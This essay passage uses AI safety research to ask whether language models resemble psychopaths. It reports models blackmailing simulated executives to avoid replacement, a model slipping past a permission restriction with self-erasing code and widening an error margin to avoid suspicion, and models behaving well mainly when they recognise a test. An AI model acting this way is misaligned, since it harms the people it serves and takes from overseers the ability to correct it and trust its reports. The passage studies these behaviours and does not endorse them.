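The evidence that sounds most like psychopathy comes from tests of models as agents, which carry out tasks using email and other tools. Sofroniew and colleagues took their blackmail scenario from tests that Lynch and colleagues ran in 2025 and Anthropic published. Those tests placed models in simulated companies, and models from every developer tested resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Reblitz-Richardson reports that some models acknowledged in their reasoning that they were about to violate an ethical rule, then did it anyway. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models act as agents.

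A model that names the ethical problem with an act and does it anyway fits the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. But this behavior also fits ordinary wrongdoers, most of whom have some conscience. A model that expresses qualms and then commits blackmail is, in this respect, more like them than like someone without remorse. The version of Claude with less of the "nervous" vector expressed few qualms, so it is a better match for the psychopath.

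Pressure from a goal explains much of this behaviour. The models chose better in Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios when he removed the incentive, and steering the model away from "desperate" stopped the blackmail. We don't usually call people psychopaths if they behave badly only under pressure, because psychopathic traits should show in many parts of someone's life.

Models may also be playing a part. A secret affair, a ruthless manager and a deadline minutes away resemble the plot of a thriller, and a system that continues text may continue it as one. After the researchers reduced "calm", one transcript included the line "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL", which reads like a film script. Peiris mentions a 2026 study by Payne in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises and never chose accommodation or withdrawal. Fiction about nuclear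 crises seldom ends in a quiet withdrawal, so the models may have been following the genre. But if a model treats a real crisis as a story, the emails it sends or the weapons it uses will still have real effects.

Role-play can also make models look better than they are. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The final version might behave equally well in a real company, or it might behave well only when it recognises a test. Blair's offenders also had a reason to look better than they were, because they wanted to leave a secure hospital. With models, researchers can make the tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised them.

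An agent may also misunderstand what it has permission to do. A model told to fix a program and given access to a whole server may treat everything on the server as part of the job. Its mistake would be like that of a new employee who throws away important papers while tidying a colleague's desk. Misunderstanding can't easily explain attempts to hide what happened, though. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes one episode in which the model got round a restriction on its permissions with code that erased itself, and another in which it widened a margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

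These two episodes are the closest match to the cunning side of psychopathy, but the report gives no emotion-vector results for them. Anthropic analysed them with other tools, which detected patterns related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. Peiris proposes running the vectors on the same episodes. If the "nervous" or "guilty" vector rose while the model hid what it had done, the model would look more like an anxious cheat. If both stayed flat, it would look more like Cleckley's patients, unless Peiris is right and the vectors miss what matters in such cases.
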